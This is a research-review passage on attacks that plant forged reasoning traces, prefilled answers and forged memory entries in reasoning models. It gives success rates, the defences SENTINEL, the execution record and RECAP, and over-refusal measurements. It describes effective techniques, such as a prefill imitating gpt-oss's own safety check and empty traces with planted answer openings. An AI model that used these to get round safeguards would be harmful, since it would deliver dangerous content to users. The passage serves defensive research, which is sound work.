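The same researchers built a defense called SENTINEL, which examines entries before they enter the memory. Its main part looks for five signs of forgery: a source that doesn't match the content, claims about more past runs than the memory holds, a high density of suspicious phrases, implausibly perfect records, and typical opening formulas. Each sign gets a score s between 0 and 1, and the filter rejects an entry if

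0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) > 0.5

Two signs at full strength give only 0.4, so an entry has to show at least three of them. SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate to 0% for the medical and shopping agents and 6% for the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 genuine entries.

These results are weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a determined attacker, because the researchers drew up its list of suspicious phrases by studying FARMA's own templates. In their tests, the filter gave no significant protection against forgeries that someone had reworded with knowledge of it.

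Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, followed this up in August. They built their own copy of SENTINEL's main filter and tested it with reworded forgeries on the same three kinds of agent. They also had a language model write new forgeries automatically, given the list of signs to avoid. With both GPT models, the first note it wrote got past the filter and misled the agent. The results for the reworded forgeries they wrote by hand, with 300 trials per cell, were:

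| Model | No defense | SENTINEL | Record of executed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 100.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 44.3% | 0% |

Rahman and Kim conclude from Llama's lower figure that more capable models are easier to mislead because they understand hints that a weaker model misses. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the GPT-5 models resisted better than gpt-oss and o4-mini in the CoT Forgery test.

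Rahman and Kim's copy of SENTINEL also rejected a third of the genuine entries, whereas the original test had found no false alarms. The results differ because Rahman and Kim wrote genuine entries in three styles, and the filter rejected the one that resembled a formal audit log. A filter that reads only the text cannot distinguish a true statement that a check took place from a false one in the same words.

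#### A record of what the agent did

Rahman and Kim's alternative ignores the wording of the memory. The program that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate record, and adds an entry only when a safety step has really run. Each entry contains the action a, its subject x (the data source, for example), a step number s, and a tag m computed with a secret key k:

mᵢ = MAC(k, aᵢ, xᵢ, sᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

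The tags are the same kind of message authentication code that protects a provider's reasoning blocks. Each tag depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry invalidates the chain. When the agent decides to skip a safety step, the program checks the chain and looks for a matching entry about the same subject. If it finds none, it carries out the step anyway.

Signing the memory entries did not help in Rahman and Kim's tests. Signed forgeries succeeded as often as forgeries against an undefended agent, because the attacker had taken over a component with permission to write to the memory, so its signatures were valid. A signature proves where an entry came from, but not that the check it describes happened. Always repeating the safety step stopped every attack, but it meant the agent could never rely on its records to skip work. The separate record also stopped every attack, and it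 still let the agent skip steps it had completed.

The 0% in the table follows almost directly from the design, because the program overrules the agent, which is as easy to mislead as before. The protection covers only the decisions a developer has connected to the record, and it fails if an attacker obtains the key. An entry can also become misleading if the data change after the check, so a developer would need to set an expiry date.

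The method works because "this source has passed validation" is a claim about an event that a program can record. CoT Forgery in a chat instead relies on the claim that a policy allows the model to answer a harmful request. A program cannot check that claim against a log of past actions, so the model still has to judge it.

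## Does ordinary safety training hold when the trace is tampered with?

Ordinary safety training, meaning training that never plants bad reasoning for a model to correct, makes answers safer after a planted trace, but it helps less than it does on plain requests. In tests by Peng and colleagues, reinforcement learning removed more than 90% of harmful answers to plain StrongREJECT requests, but only about 62% of those that followed a planted trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which learned to reason about safety rules, mostly withstand generic planted reasoning, but an imitation of their own safety check defeats them, as does an empty trace followed by a planted opening for the answer.

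### How the training works

The cheapest method is supervised fine-tuning on safe traces. Each training example contains a harmful request x, a trace that considers it carefully, and a safe final answer. If y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the trace and the answer, training reduces

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In ordinary safety training, the model learns to predict each token of a safe example from the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens are also safe, so the model learns to start and continue careful reasoning, but not what to write after reasoning that already contains a decision to comply with the request.

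*SafeChain* presented a dataset of 40,000 examples, which its creators believed was the first safety dataset with long reasoning traces. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,000 examples but selected them strictly. The researchers gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers wrote a safety policy for each. DeepSeek-R1 then used the matching policy to write a trace and an answer for each request. GPT-4o rated the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The researchers reduced these to 1,000 by repeatedly dropping examples from overrepresented categories and sources. Training an 8B model on the final set took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

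STAR-1 is based on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024. The method uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a model to reason over written safety rules in its trace before it answers. Wang and colleagues thought it worked well but was expensive and depended on private data. In STAR-1, R1 was given the policy while it wrote each example, but the finished example contains only the request, the trace and the answer, so a model trained on it has to learn to recall the rules. OpenAI also trained o4-mini and the gpt-oss models to reason about its safety policies.

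Reinforcement learning doesn't need example traces. Peng and colleagues used an algorithm called DAPO, in which the model writes 16 outputs for each request and a reward model rates how safe each final answer is. An output with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training raises the probability of an output's tokens if the output's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. To keep updates small, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability further in that direction once it has risen to 1.28 times its old value or fallen to 0.8 times. The trace isn't rewarded separately, but its tokens receive the same advantage as the answer, so traces that lead to safe answers become more common.

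A model that is already fairly safe gets little practice at recovery this way. Peng and colleagues made one pass through 1,000 harmful requests with 16 answers each, or 16,000 outputs. The hypothetical model from the first section would recover from an approving trace in only about 64 of them. DAPO also skips any request for which all 16 answers score well, so the model soon stops learning from requests it reliably refuses.

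### Scores with and without a planted trace

Peng and colleagues compared these methods on DeepSeek Llama-8B and DeepSeek Qwen-14B. They trained their own fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning baselines on the same 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse, and 3,000 math problems. The table shows StrongREJECT safety scores in percent, averaged over three runs. The planted traces came from Qwen-1.5B, as in the earlier test.

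| Training | 8B, plain | 8B, planted | Gap | 14B, plain | 14B, planted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 57.83 | 45.05 | 12.78 | 68.69 | 49.20 | 19.49 |
| SafeChain | 68.05 | 60.38 | 7.67 | 69.65 | 54.95 | 14.70 |
| STAR-1 | 77.00 | 59.42 | 17.58 | 82.74 | 59.11 | 23.63 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.48 | 57.51 | 15.97 | 85.43 | 59.11 | 26.32 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96.81 | 79.23 | 17.58 | 99.04 | 80.51 | 18.53 |

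Every method raised both scores, although SafeChain barely changed the 14B model's score on plain requests. A gap between the two scores remained in every case, and for STAR-1 and fine-tuning it was wider than before training.

The size of the gap is a poor measure of protection, however. SafeChain has the smallest gap for both models, mainly because it achieved so little on plain requests. A better measure is the share of harmful answers that each method removed. Reinforcement learning cut the 8B model's harmful answers to plain requests from 42.17% to 3.19%, so it removed 1 − 3.19/42.17, or 92% of them. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

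| Training | 8B, plain | 8B, planted | 14B, plain | 14B, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 24% | 28% | 3% | 11% |
| STAR-1 | 45% | 26% | 45% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning | 37% | 23% | 53% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 62% | 97% | 62% |

STAR-1 and fine-tuning lost about half or more of their benefit when the trace was planted, except for fine-tuning on the 8B model, which lost somewhat less. On planted traces, the three methods based on examples were within a few points of one another, and with 313 requests, differences that small may be due to chance. Reinforcement learning was clearly better, but a fifth of the answers were still harmful.

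Testing a model only on plain requests reveals little about its safety when the trace is tampered with. After reinforcement learning, the 14B model gave harmful answers to 3 of the 313 plain requests, compared with 10 for the 8B model. With planted traces, the numbers were 61 and 65, so the larger model was only slightly safer.

A third model, Qwen3-4B, had similar results after the same kind of reinforcement learning, scoring 95.60% on plain requests and 80.21% with planted traces. The thinking version of that model had scored 95.21% and 76.68% without any extra training, so there was little to gain on plain requests, and most of the weakness to planted traces remained. Peng and colleagues also tracked the 8B model during training. Its score on planted traces rose slowly and then leveled off, so more training of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

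The form of the reward did matter. When the researchers replaced the continuous safety rating used in the main runs with a safe-or-unsafe label, the 8B model's score with planted traces rose from 79.23% to 84.66%, while its plain score stayed at 96.81%. A single comparison can't establish that labels are better, but this is another case where two models have the same plain score and differ when the trace is tampered with.

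#### When the whole trace is planted

The models in the table could still write more reasoning after the planted 200 words. Peng and colleagues also replaced the whole trace, so that the model had to go straight to its final answer. After reinforcement learning, the 8B model's safety score fell further, from 79.23% to 70.29%, and the 14B model's fell from 80.51% to 73.48%. The reasoning that these models added had therefore prevented some harmful answers. But they still answered safely in about 70% of cases without writing any of the trace, so some of what they learned must act on the final answer directly.

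#### Planted traces and disguised requests

The training method that works best against planted traces is not always best against other attacks. WildJailbreak is a set of harmful requests disguised with tactics that users have tried in real conversations. On these, the 8B model scored 72.90% after reinforcement learning and 75.50% after STAR-1, although reinforcement learning had been 20 points ahead on planted traces. On FORTRESS, a set of 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, the scores were 68.86% after reinforcement learning and 78.49% after STAR-1. STAR-1's examples make the model check a request against a list of rules, which may help it recognize a disguised harmful request. With a planted trace, the request is not disguised, and the difficulty is abandoning reasoning that has already started.

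Over-refusal doesn't explain the remaining gap either. Reinforcement learning reduced the 8B model's helpfulness score on XSTest from 90.40% to 78.00%, so some of its safety may have come from refusing more often in general. But the 14B model's score rose slightly, from 96.00% to 96.80%, and its answers after planted traces were about as safe as the 8B model's.

#### Two very different scores for STAR-1

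Wang and colleagues report that, in their own tests, STAR-1 raised the same 8B model's safety score on StrongREJECT from 59.1% to 100.0%, whereas Peng and colleagues measured 77.00%. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, while Wang and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. They chose Llama-Guard because *SafeChain* had found that it agreed with human labels 88.2% of the time, more often than three alternatives did.

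The two judges gave the untrained model almost the same score, 59.1% and 57.83%, so GPT-4o is not simply stricter. Llama-Guard may be more lenient toward the kind of answer that STAR-1 teaches, or the two groups may have trained or sampled the model differently. The comparison between plain and planted traces doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because Peng and colleagues used one judge for both. They also checked GPT-4o against three people on 250 answers. The people rated 82.0% of the answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning as safe, and GPT-4o rated 82.4% as safe.

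### A model trained to reason about policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are useful for testing policy reasoning because they have open weights. Struppek and colleagues gave them the same 115 generic prefills per request as the other models in their study. On ClearHarm, with prefills in the trace, the 120B model gave harmful output for 25.1% of requests and the 20B model for 25.7%, compared with 0.6% and 3.9% for plain requests. The next most resistant model in the study, the 4B version of Qwen3-2507 Thinking, gave harmful output for 69.8% of requests with prefills.

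The researchers read some of the responses to see why. After the planted text, gpt-oss usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. Less often, it ended its reasoning quickly and put the harmful content in the final answer.

They then designed a prefill specifically for gpt-oss. They had noticed from its responses to borderline requests that it typically begins its trace with a short safety analysis. Their prefill imitated this analysis for each request and concluded that the request was safe. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests without much refinement, while the best generic strategy had reached only 17.3% on the 120B model and 7.8% on the 20B model.

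After generic text, the model can still carry out the safety check itself. Tailored text supplies the result of the check, and the model then seems to treat the matter as settled. This fits the finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues that gpt-oss-20b's final answers hardly vary once its trace is fixed. It also fits the high success rate of forged reasoning in gpt-oss's own style, even when the forgery was only in the prompt. Training a model to decide by reasoning about policy makes the outcome depend more on that reasoning, so a convincing forgery becomes more useful to an attacker.

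Reasoning about rules doesn't by itself explain why gpt-oss resists generic prefills. STAR-1 also teaches models to reason about rules, but the models that Peng and colleagues trained on it handled planted traces no better than models with ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, and its models differ from the DeepSeek ones in size, data and many other ways. For a fair test, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one with the written policies and one without, and plant the same traces in both.

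### Deleting the reasoning

An attacker can also avoid the safety check by leaving the trace empty. If safety depended entirely on the trace, this alone should make a model comply. Struppek and colleagues tested empty traces on several model families, with and without a planted opening for the final answer. The table gives the percentage of ClearHarm requests for which at least one of 115 attempts produced harmful output.

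| Model | Normal reasoning | Planted trace | Empty trace | Empty trace, planted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6 | 25.1 | 29.6 | 100.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 99.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 83.2 | 99.4 | 14.0 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-32B | 77.1 | 96.1 | 8.4 | 96.6 |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 74.3 | 97.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-1.5B | 74.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 95.0 |
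| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 97.8 | 8.9 | 96.6 |

Emptying the trace made gpt-oss less safe, but much of its safety remained. The 120B model went from almost never giving harmful output to doing so for 29.6% of requests, so its reasoning normally prevents some harm. It still refused the other 70% in all 115 attempts. On StrongREJECT, the rate of harmful output with an empty trace was only 6.4% for the 120B model and 0.6% for the 20B model.

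Most of the DeepSeek models showed the opposite effect. Qwen-32B gave harmful output for 77.1% of requests when it reasoned and for 8.4% when it could not.

This agrees with *SafeChain* (early 2025), which found that R1 models were safest with an empty trace (ZeroThink). Two other changes also made the models safer, though by less. LessThink starts the trace with a short statement that the model can answer without much thought. MoreThink prevents the model from closing the trace until it has tried to do so ten times or written 10,000 tokens. The paper's explanation is that the models have a strong tendency to respond safely, which an unsafe trace can override, and that very long reasoning gives them more chance to correct course. Both the shortest and the longest traces were safer than normal ones, so length alone can't account for the harm.

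#### How much of the improvement is real

Part of the fall in the DeepSeek figures comes from the scoring. Struppek and colleagues counted harmful text in the trace as a success for the attacker, and an empty trace can't contain any. *SafeChain* shows how common such text was, because it judged traces and final answers separately for the R1 models. On StrongREJECT, the results were:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
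|---|---|---|
| Safe trace | 41.1% | 1.7% |
| Unsafe trace | 22.4% | 34.8% |

Overall, 58.9% of responses were unsafe in the trace or the final answer, but only 36.5% had an unsafe final answer. Scoring only the final answer would therefore reduce the number of responses counted as unsafe by roughly two fifths. That could explain a good part of the improvement in Llama-8B, but hardly the fall from 77.1% to 8.4% in Qwen-32B.

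In the same table, these models' answers tended to follow their traces. Answers were unsafe after 4% of safe traces (1.7 out of 42.8) and 61% of unsafe ones (34.8 out of 57.2). Differences between the requests could explain part of this gap, but planted traces changed the answers in the same direction when the requests stayed the same.

#### Whether safety is in the trace

The effect of an empty trace varies within the DeepSeek family. An 8B model that DeepSeek trained on outputs of the newer R1 gave harmful output for only 14.5% of requests when it reasoned, but for 22.3% when its trace was empty. Like gpt-oss, it became less safe. The effect seems to depend on how well a model reasons about harm. An empty trace makes a model less safe if its reasoning would have led it to refuse, and safer if its reasoning would have led it to comply. Qwen-1.5B is an exception, since it reasoned badly and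 did even worse without reasoning, perhaps because such a small model had little safety apart from its reasoning.

It is less clear why the DeepSeek models refuse when the trace is empty. They might have inherited these refusals from the models DeepSeek started with. But according to *SafeChain*, only the 70B model was built on a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already had thorough safety training. If inheritance were the main cause, emptying the trace should have helped that model most. Its rate fell from 63.1% to 36.3%, a much smaller improvement than in Qwen-32B, which was not built on a chat model.

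In every model family, prefilling the start of the final answer overcame whatever safety remained without the trace for at least 93.9% of requests (last column of the first table in this part). This is the weakness we would expect from shallow safety training. Training gpt-oss to reason about policy added a safeguard in the trace but left the start of the answer about as vulnerable to prefilling as in the other models.

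An empty trace could still be a useful defense for a provider that hosts one of the weaker DeepSeek models and doesn't let customers prefill answers. But the provider would give up the reasoning that is the main purpose of such a model, and on gpt-oss an empty trace would make answers less safe.

Losing the ability to reason also makes the model less useful to an attacker. With an empty trace and a planted opening, almost all the generic strategies lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on MATH500 by 10 to 54 points, from 96.2%. The tailored prefill, which lets the model go on reasoning, lowered it by only 4.8 points and produced longer harmful responses, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754. Emptying the trace is enough to get facts the model already knows, but an attacker who needs it to work out a difficult problem would do better to imitate its safety check.

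## Can a model be trained to recover from flawed reasoning?

A model can learn to recover from flawed reasoning by practising during training. Peng and colleagues planted bad reasoning at the start of some outputs during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for reaching a good answer anyway. After this training, DeepSeek Llama-8B gave safe answers to 98.7% of StrongREJECT requests with planted reasoning, compared with 79.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) independently reimplemented the method and found smaller benefits. The models trained in that replication also did much worse on a harder test, which combined disguised requests with unsafe reasoning that appears to come from the same models before training.

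Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), supplies flawed reasoning traces that the model didn't generate itself. This gives the model the practice it lacks in recovering from them.

### Where the flawed traces come from

RECAP uses the same 5,000 harmful, harmless and mathematics prompts as the ordinary reinforcement learning in the previous section.

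For the harmful requests, the researchers took unsafe reasoning from DeepSeek Qwen-7B, which has weak safety training. The model generated five traces per request, and the researchers kept one that Llama-Guard labeled unsafe. If Llama-Guard labeled none of them unsafe, they kept the one it rated least likely to be safe. They then cut the trace to its first 500 words.

For the harmless requests, they needed reasoning with the opposite fault, too much caution. To get it, they fine-tuned a copy of Qwen-7B on only the harmful-request part of STAR-1, where most examples lead to a refusal. The resulting model often refused harmless requests too, and they used its reasoning about those requests as the over-cautious traces.

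The researchers planted traces in half of the harmful and harmless requests, or about 1,000 of the 5,000 prompts, and in none of the mathematics problems. They prepared all the traces before training. During training, the model wrote 16 continuations for each prompt, all starting from the same planted text.

The reward depended only on the request and the final answer. Granite Guardian, a safety classifier from IBM, rated the answers to harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored the answers to harmless requests, giving 0 for a refusal, 1 for helping and 0.5 for unclear cases. Math answers earned a reward if they were correct.

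Scoring the whole trace as well could lead a judge to penalize even a good recovery for the 500 deliberately flawed words before it. Rewarding only the answer lets the model recover in its own way, and developers can use RECAP without changing an ordinary training pipeline. The model's own additions to the trace receive the same advantage as the answer, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The objective

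RECAP uses the DAPO algorithm and changes which tokens it trains on. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase

J(θ) = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ min( rᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) Aᵢ ) ]

where i runs from 1 to G, and t runs from t₀ to the end of output i. The symbols are:

- E is the average over training prompts x and over groups of outputs that the model wrote for them before the current update.
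- G is the number of outputs per prompt, which is 16.
- oᵢ is the i-th output, including any planted text, and oᵢₜ is its t-th token.
- t₀ is the first token that counts. It is 1 for an ordinary prompt and ℓ + 1 for a prompt with ℓ planted tokens.
- N is the number of tokens that count, added up over all G outputs.
- rᵢₜ is the new probability of token oᵢₜ divided by its old probability, given x and the tokens before it.
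- clip keeps rᵢₜ between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, with ε₁ = 0.2 and ε₂ = 0.28.
- Aᵢ is the advantage of output i, (Rᵢ − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards), where Rᵢ is its reward.

DAPO also discards a prompt if the G rewards in its group are all zero or all above a threshold τ.

Suppose that G is 4 and that a harmful request has a planted trace that approves it. Two of the four continuations turn back and end in a safe answer, so they earn a reward of 1. The other two end in a harmful answer and earn 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are

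(1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for each success, and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for each failure

Every token the model wrote in the two successes becomes more likely, and every token it wrote in the two failures becomes less likely. If a token had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.128 in a success or lowering it below 0.08 in a failure brings no further gain in that update.

If all four continuations earn 0, the standard deviation is zero, the advantages are undefined, and DAPO discards the group. The model learns nothing from that group, so it must already recover some of the time before RECAP can teach it to recover more often. In groups of 16, if each continuation independently has a 20% chance of recovering, 97% of groups contain at least one success, but with a 1% chance only 15% do. A rare success also has a strong effect, because one success among 15 failures has an advantage of about +3.9,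 compared with −0.26 for each failure.

DeepSeek Llama-8B easily met this condition, since it gave safe answers after 45% of planted traces before this training. The safety reward in the main runs was also a continuous rating, so 16 harmful answers would rarely all score exactly zero, and training could probably still favor the least harmful ones.

#### Why the planted tokens don't count

The model did not choose the planted tokens, so the reward carries no information about whether they were good choices. Training the model to imitate them would teach it to write unsafe reasoning. In a group like the one above, though, their effects would mostly cancel. Each planted token appears in all four outputs, where it has the same probability ratio r, and its total contribution would be

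r × (1 + 1 − 1 − 1) = 0

until clipping intervenes. The planted tokens would still increase N, which would reduce the weight of every token the model wrote. A 500-word trace is roughly 670 tokens. The 14B model that Peng and colleagues trained with RECAP wrote about 480 tokens per harmful request after a planted trace, so counting planted text of that length would more than halve the weight of the rest.

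### Results after training

Peng and colleagues trained DeepSeek Llama-8B and DeepSeek Qwen-14B with RECAP and compared them with the same models after ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives safety scores for the first four tests, helpfulness scores on harmless requests for the next two, and the percentage of mathematics problems solved for the last three. FORTRESS has both adversarial and harmless requests. Only the test in the second row uses planted text.

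| Test | 8B, ordinary | 8B, RECAP | 14B, ordinary | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain | 96.81 | 99.68 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| StrongREJECT, planted | 79.23 | 98.70 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| WildJailbreak | 72.90 | 88.75 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| FORTRESS, adversarial | 68.86 | 86.84 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| XSTest | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
| FORTRESS, harmless | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 97.60 |
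| MATH500 | 82.20 | 83.60 | 88.80 | 90.00 |
| GSM8K | 93.71 | 93.72 | 97.19 | 97.77 |
| AIME 2024 | 66.67 | 70.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 |

After RECAP, planted traces led to harmful answers for about 4 of the 313 requests with the 8B model and 6 with the 14B model, compared with 65 and 61 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Relative to the untrained models, RECAP reduced harmful answers after planted traces by 98% and 96%, compared with 62% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

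Scores on plain StrongREJECT requests were already close to the maximum. Scores on the two jailbreak sets had more room to improve and rose by 15 points on average, although neither set contains planted text. Peng and colleagues report this gain as 21.0%, which is an average of relative changes. During training, ordinary reinforcement learning was ahead on WildJailbreak at first, but its progress slowed and RECAP overtook it.

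The effect on over-refusal is less certain. The 8B model's XSTest score was 14 points higher with RECAP, but its score of 78.00% after ordinary reinforcement learning was unusually low. In the paper's other experiments, this model scored between 89% and 92% after ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward or different prompts, about as well as with RECAP. The 14B model's score didn't change, but a third model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 72.11% to 91.00%.

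These tests also don't directly measure recovery from over-cautious reasoning, because the researchers planted no text in them. The paper has one example of planted over-cautious reasoning, in which a question about how to kill a Python process is followed by an opening that says the model should refuse. The model with ordinary training continued toward a refusal, while the RECAP model turned to safe ways of closing the program and explained them.

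Models trained with RECAP kept their mathematical ability, even though the researchers included no flawed mathematics in the training. The 8B model's gain on AIME 2024 was one problem out of 30. When the researchers repeated the mathematics tests over three training runs, RECAP matched or slightly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning, but they don't claim that the method caused the small gains.

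RECAP made some outputs longer. On plain StrongREJECT requests, the 14B model's traces grew from 222 to 262 tokens on average, and its answers from 149 to 292. On MATH500 and GSM8K, its traces became somewhat shorter.

RECAP's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the exact reward or algorithm. With GRPO, an older algorithm that DAPO builds on, the 8B RECAP model scored 98.72% on planted traces and 86.75% on WildJailbreak. With a safe-or-unsafe label instead of the continuous rating, it scored 96.49% and 82.15%, compared with 84.66% and 72.85% for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same label. RECAP was safer with the continuous rating, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning handled planted traces better with the label.

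### Why flawed traces help

The best evidence about why RECAP works comes from planting sound reasoning instead. Peng and colleagues trained the 8B model on harmful requests from STAR-1 in three ways. One version had unsafe traces from Qwen-1.5B planted in it, one had no planted traces, and one had the careful traces that come with STAR-1. The scores, in percent, were:

| Reasoning planted in training | StrongREJECT, plain | StrongREJECT, planted | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | XSTest |
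|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 98.05 | 96.81 | 89.50 | 84.72 | 91.55 |
| None | 97.44 | 82.42 | 63.40 | 70.87 | 92.00 |
| Sound | 71.88 | 57.83 | 33.85 | 65.87 | 96.60 |

Planting sound reasoning in training was much worse than planting nothing. Peng and colleagues explain that a model can earn a high reward by continuing a good trace, without learning to correct a bad one. The rule for discarding groups would make this worse, because a group contains nothing to learn from if a sound opening leads all 16 continuations to a safe answer. The model also gets no practice at starting a careful trace itself, which it has to do when none is planted.

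This result supports the lack-of-practice explanation, which had not been directly tested earlier. Both kinds of planted trace get the model used to planted text, so that alone is not enough. The model needs practice with reasoning that points the wrong way and that it must abandon to earn the reward. The drop is still surprisingly large, because if half of the harmful requests had no planted trace, as in the main runs, those requests alone should have taught the model more than it learned.

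A model could also succeed by learning something narrower, such as noticing where planted text ends and its own begins. It would then object immediately after that point. Peng and colleagues checked where the RECAP model first reconsidered its reasoning after a planted trace. This happened in the first quarter of its continuation in 31.1% of cases, the second in 32.1%, the third in 24.8% and the last in 12.0%. On WildJailbreak, where no reasoning was planted, the RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2% of responses, compared with 43.9% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

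One FORTRESS request used unusual characters to hide the name of a weapon part. Both models decoded the characters. The model with ordinary training went on to look for what the user wanted, while the RECAP model considered whether supplying it would be legal and declined. This trace contained no inserted text, so the RECAP model was correcting its own reasoning.

#### How many prompts and how many words

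The researchers also varied the share of harmful requests that had a planted trace. For these tests, they trained the 8B model only on the 2,000 harmful and harmless requests and planted no over-cautious traces.

| Share planted | StrongREJECT, plain | StrongREJECT, planted | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.04 | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 |
| 25% | 99.36 | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 |
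| 50% | 98.72 | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 |
| 75% | 99.04 | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 |
| 100% | 98.72 | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 |

Training with planted traces in a quarter of the harmful requests gave most of the benefit against planted traces, but almost none against jailbreaks. Recovering from a planted trace therefore seems easier to learn than applying the same habit to a disguised request.

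Peng and colleagues chose 50% as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness. Going to 75% raised safety scores on both sets of jailbreaks but lowered helpfulness on the harmless FORTRESS requests from 94.13% to 90.40%. A developer who worried more about jailbreaks than about over-refusal could reasonably choose 75%. At 100%, the safety scores fell, which the researchers attribute to the model never practising how to begin safe reasoning on its own.

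The length of the planted text had a similar effect. As it grew from 100 to 500 words, the WildJailbreak score rose from 73.85% to 83.71% and the score on planted traces from 92.97% to 98.39%. At 700 words, these fell to 80.55% and 97.12%, and the XSTest score fell from 91.20% to 86.80%, but the FORTRESS safety score kept rising, from 82.99% to 86.45%. Peng and colleagues suspect the scores fell because the model begins to rely too much on the planted reasoning, and they settled on 500 words.

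Small differences in these tests deserve little weight. Versions of the 8B model trained without planted traces scored from 79% to 88% on planted traces, depending on the prompts and the reward. This variation is too small to explain the main effect, since every RECAP version trained with planted traces of at least 300 words in at least 50% of prompts scored above 96%.

### Attacks designed to defeat the method

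RECAP trains a model to correct its reasoning in the text that follows the planted part. An attacker might get around this by planting the whole trace, as in the previous section, so that the model can't add to it. Under this attack, the 8B model trained with RECAP still gave safe answers to 98.08% of StrongREJECT requests and the 14B model to 96.49%, compared with 70.29% and 73.48% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

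Under this attack, the model has to start its answer with a refusal that contradicts the reasoning above it. RECAP must therefore have changed how the model answers as well as how it reasons.

A second attack repeated the flawed trace. The attacker inserted the trace and let the model finish, then added an instruction to disregard everything so far and inserted the trace again. With one, two and three rounds, the RECAP model's safety scores were 98.72%, 98.08% and 97.44%. The scores after ordinary reinforcement learning were 79.23%, 70.29% and 69.65%. Most of that second drop came in the second round, so further rounds would probably have had little additional effect.

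Peng and colleagues call these attacks adaptive because they designed them to bypass the model's self-correction, but they did not adapt the reasoning to the model. In the repeated attack, the reasoning came from Qwen-1.5B, the weak model that also supplied the traces for the main test. This leaves a serious gap, because gpt-oss also resisted most generic prefills, yet 92.2% of those that imitated its own safety check succeeded. The equivalent test for RECAP would use traces in the trained model's own style, in which it appears to reconsider the request and then approves it. Neither the paper nor its appendices include such a test.

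In the main test, the attacker also got only one planted trace per StrongREJECT request, while Struppek and colleagues allowed 115 prefills. The test therefore doesn't show what a persistent attacker could obtain.

### Other sources of traces and unseen jailbreaks

The training traces came from Qwen-7B and most of the test traces from Qwen-1.5B, so the models did not just learn to recognize one model's writing. But both source models belong to the same DeepSeek family. To test a more distant source, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B twice, once with traces from Qwen-7B and once with text from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Both versions gave safe answers after 99.68% of planted traces, compared with 80.21% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their WildJailbreak scores were 90.65% and 89.88%, respectively. Developers could therefore generate one set of flawed traces and use it to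 train many different models.

The researchers also tried five attacks on the 8B model that act through the prompt and played no part in its training. Three versions of CodeAttack disguise a harmful request as a programming task, and ReNeLLM rewrites it and hides it inside a harmless scenario. GCG uses the model's parameters to search for a string of characters that makes the model start its reasoning by agreeing. The safety scores, in percent, were:

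| Attack | Untrained | Ordinary | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack, string | 29.81 | 63.08 | 84.81 |
| CodeAttack, list | 21.92 | 57.12 | 81.92 |
| CodeAttack, stack | 16.15 | 51.92 | 78.85 |
| ReNeLLM | 27.88 | 61.15 | 84.04 |
| GCG | 30.19 | 70.96 | 88.08 |

RECAP more than halved the number of harmful answers in every case. Between 12% and 21% of the attacks still succeeded, a much higher rate than for the planted traces in the main test. Only GCG uses the target model's parameters, but it searches for a prompt rather than writing a convincing line of reasoning.

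### An independent replication

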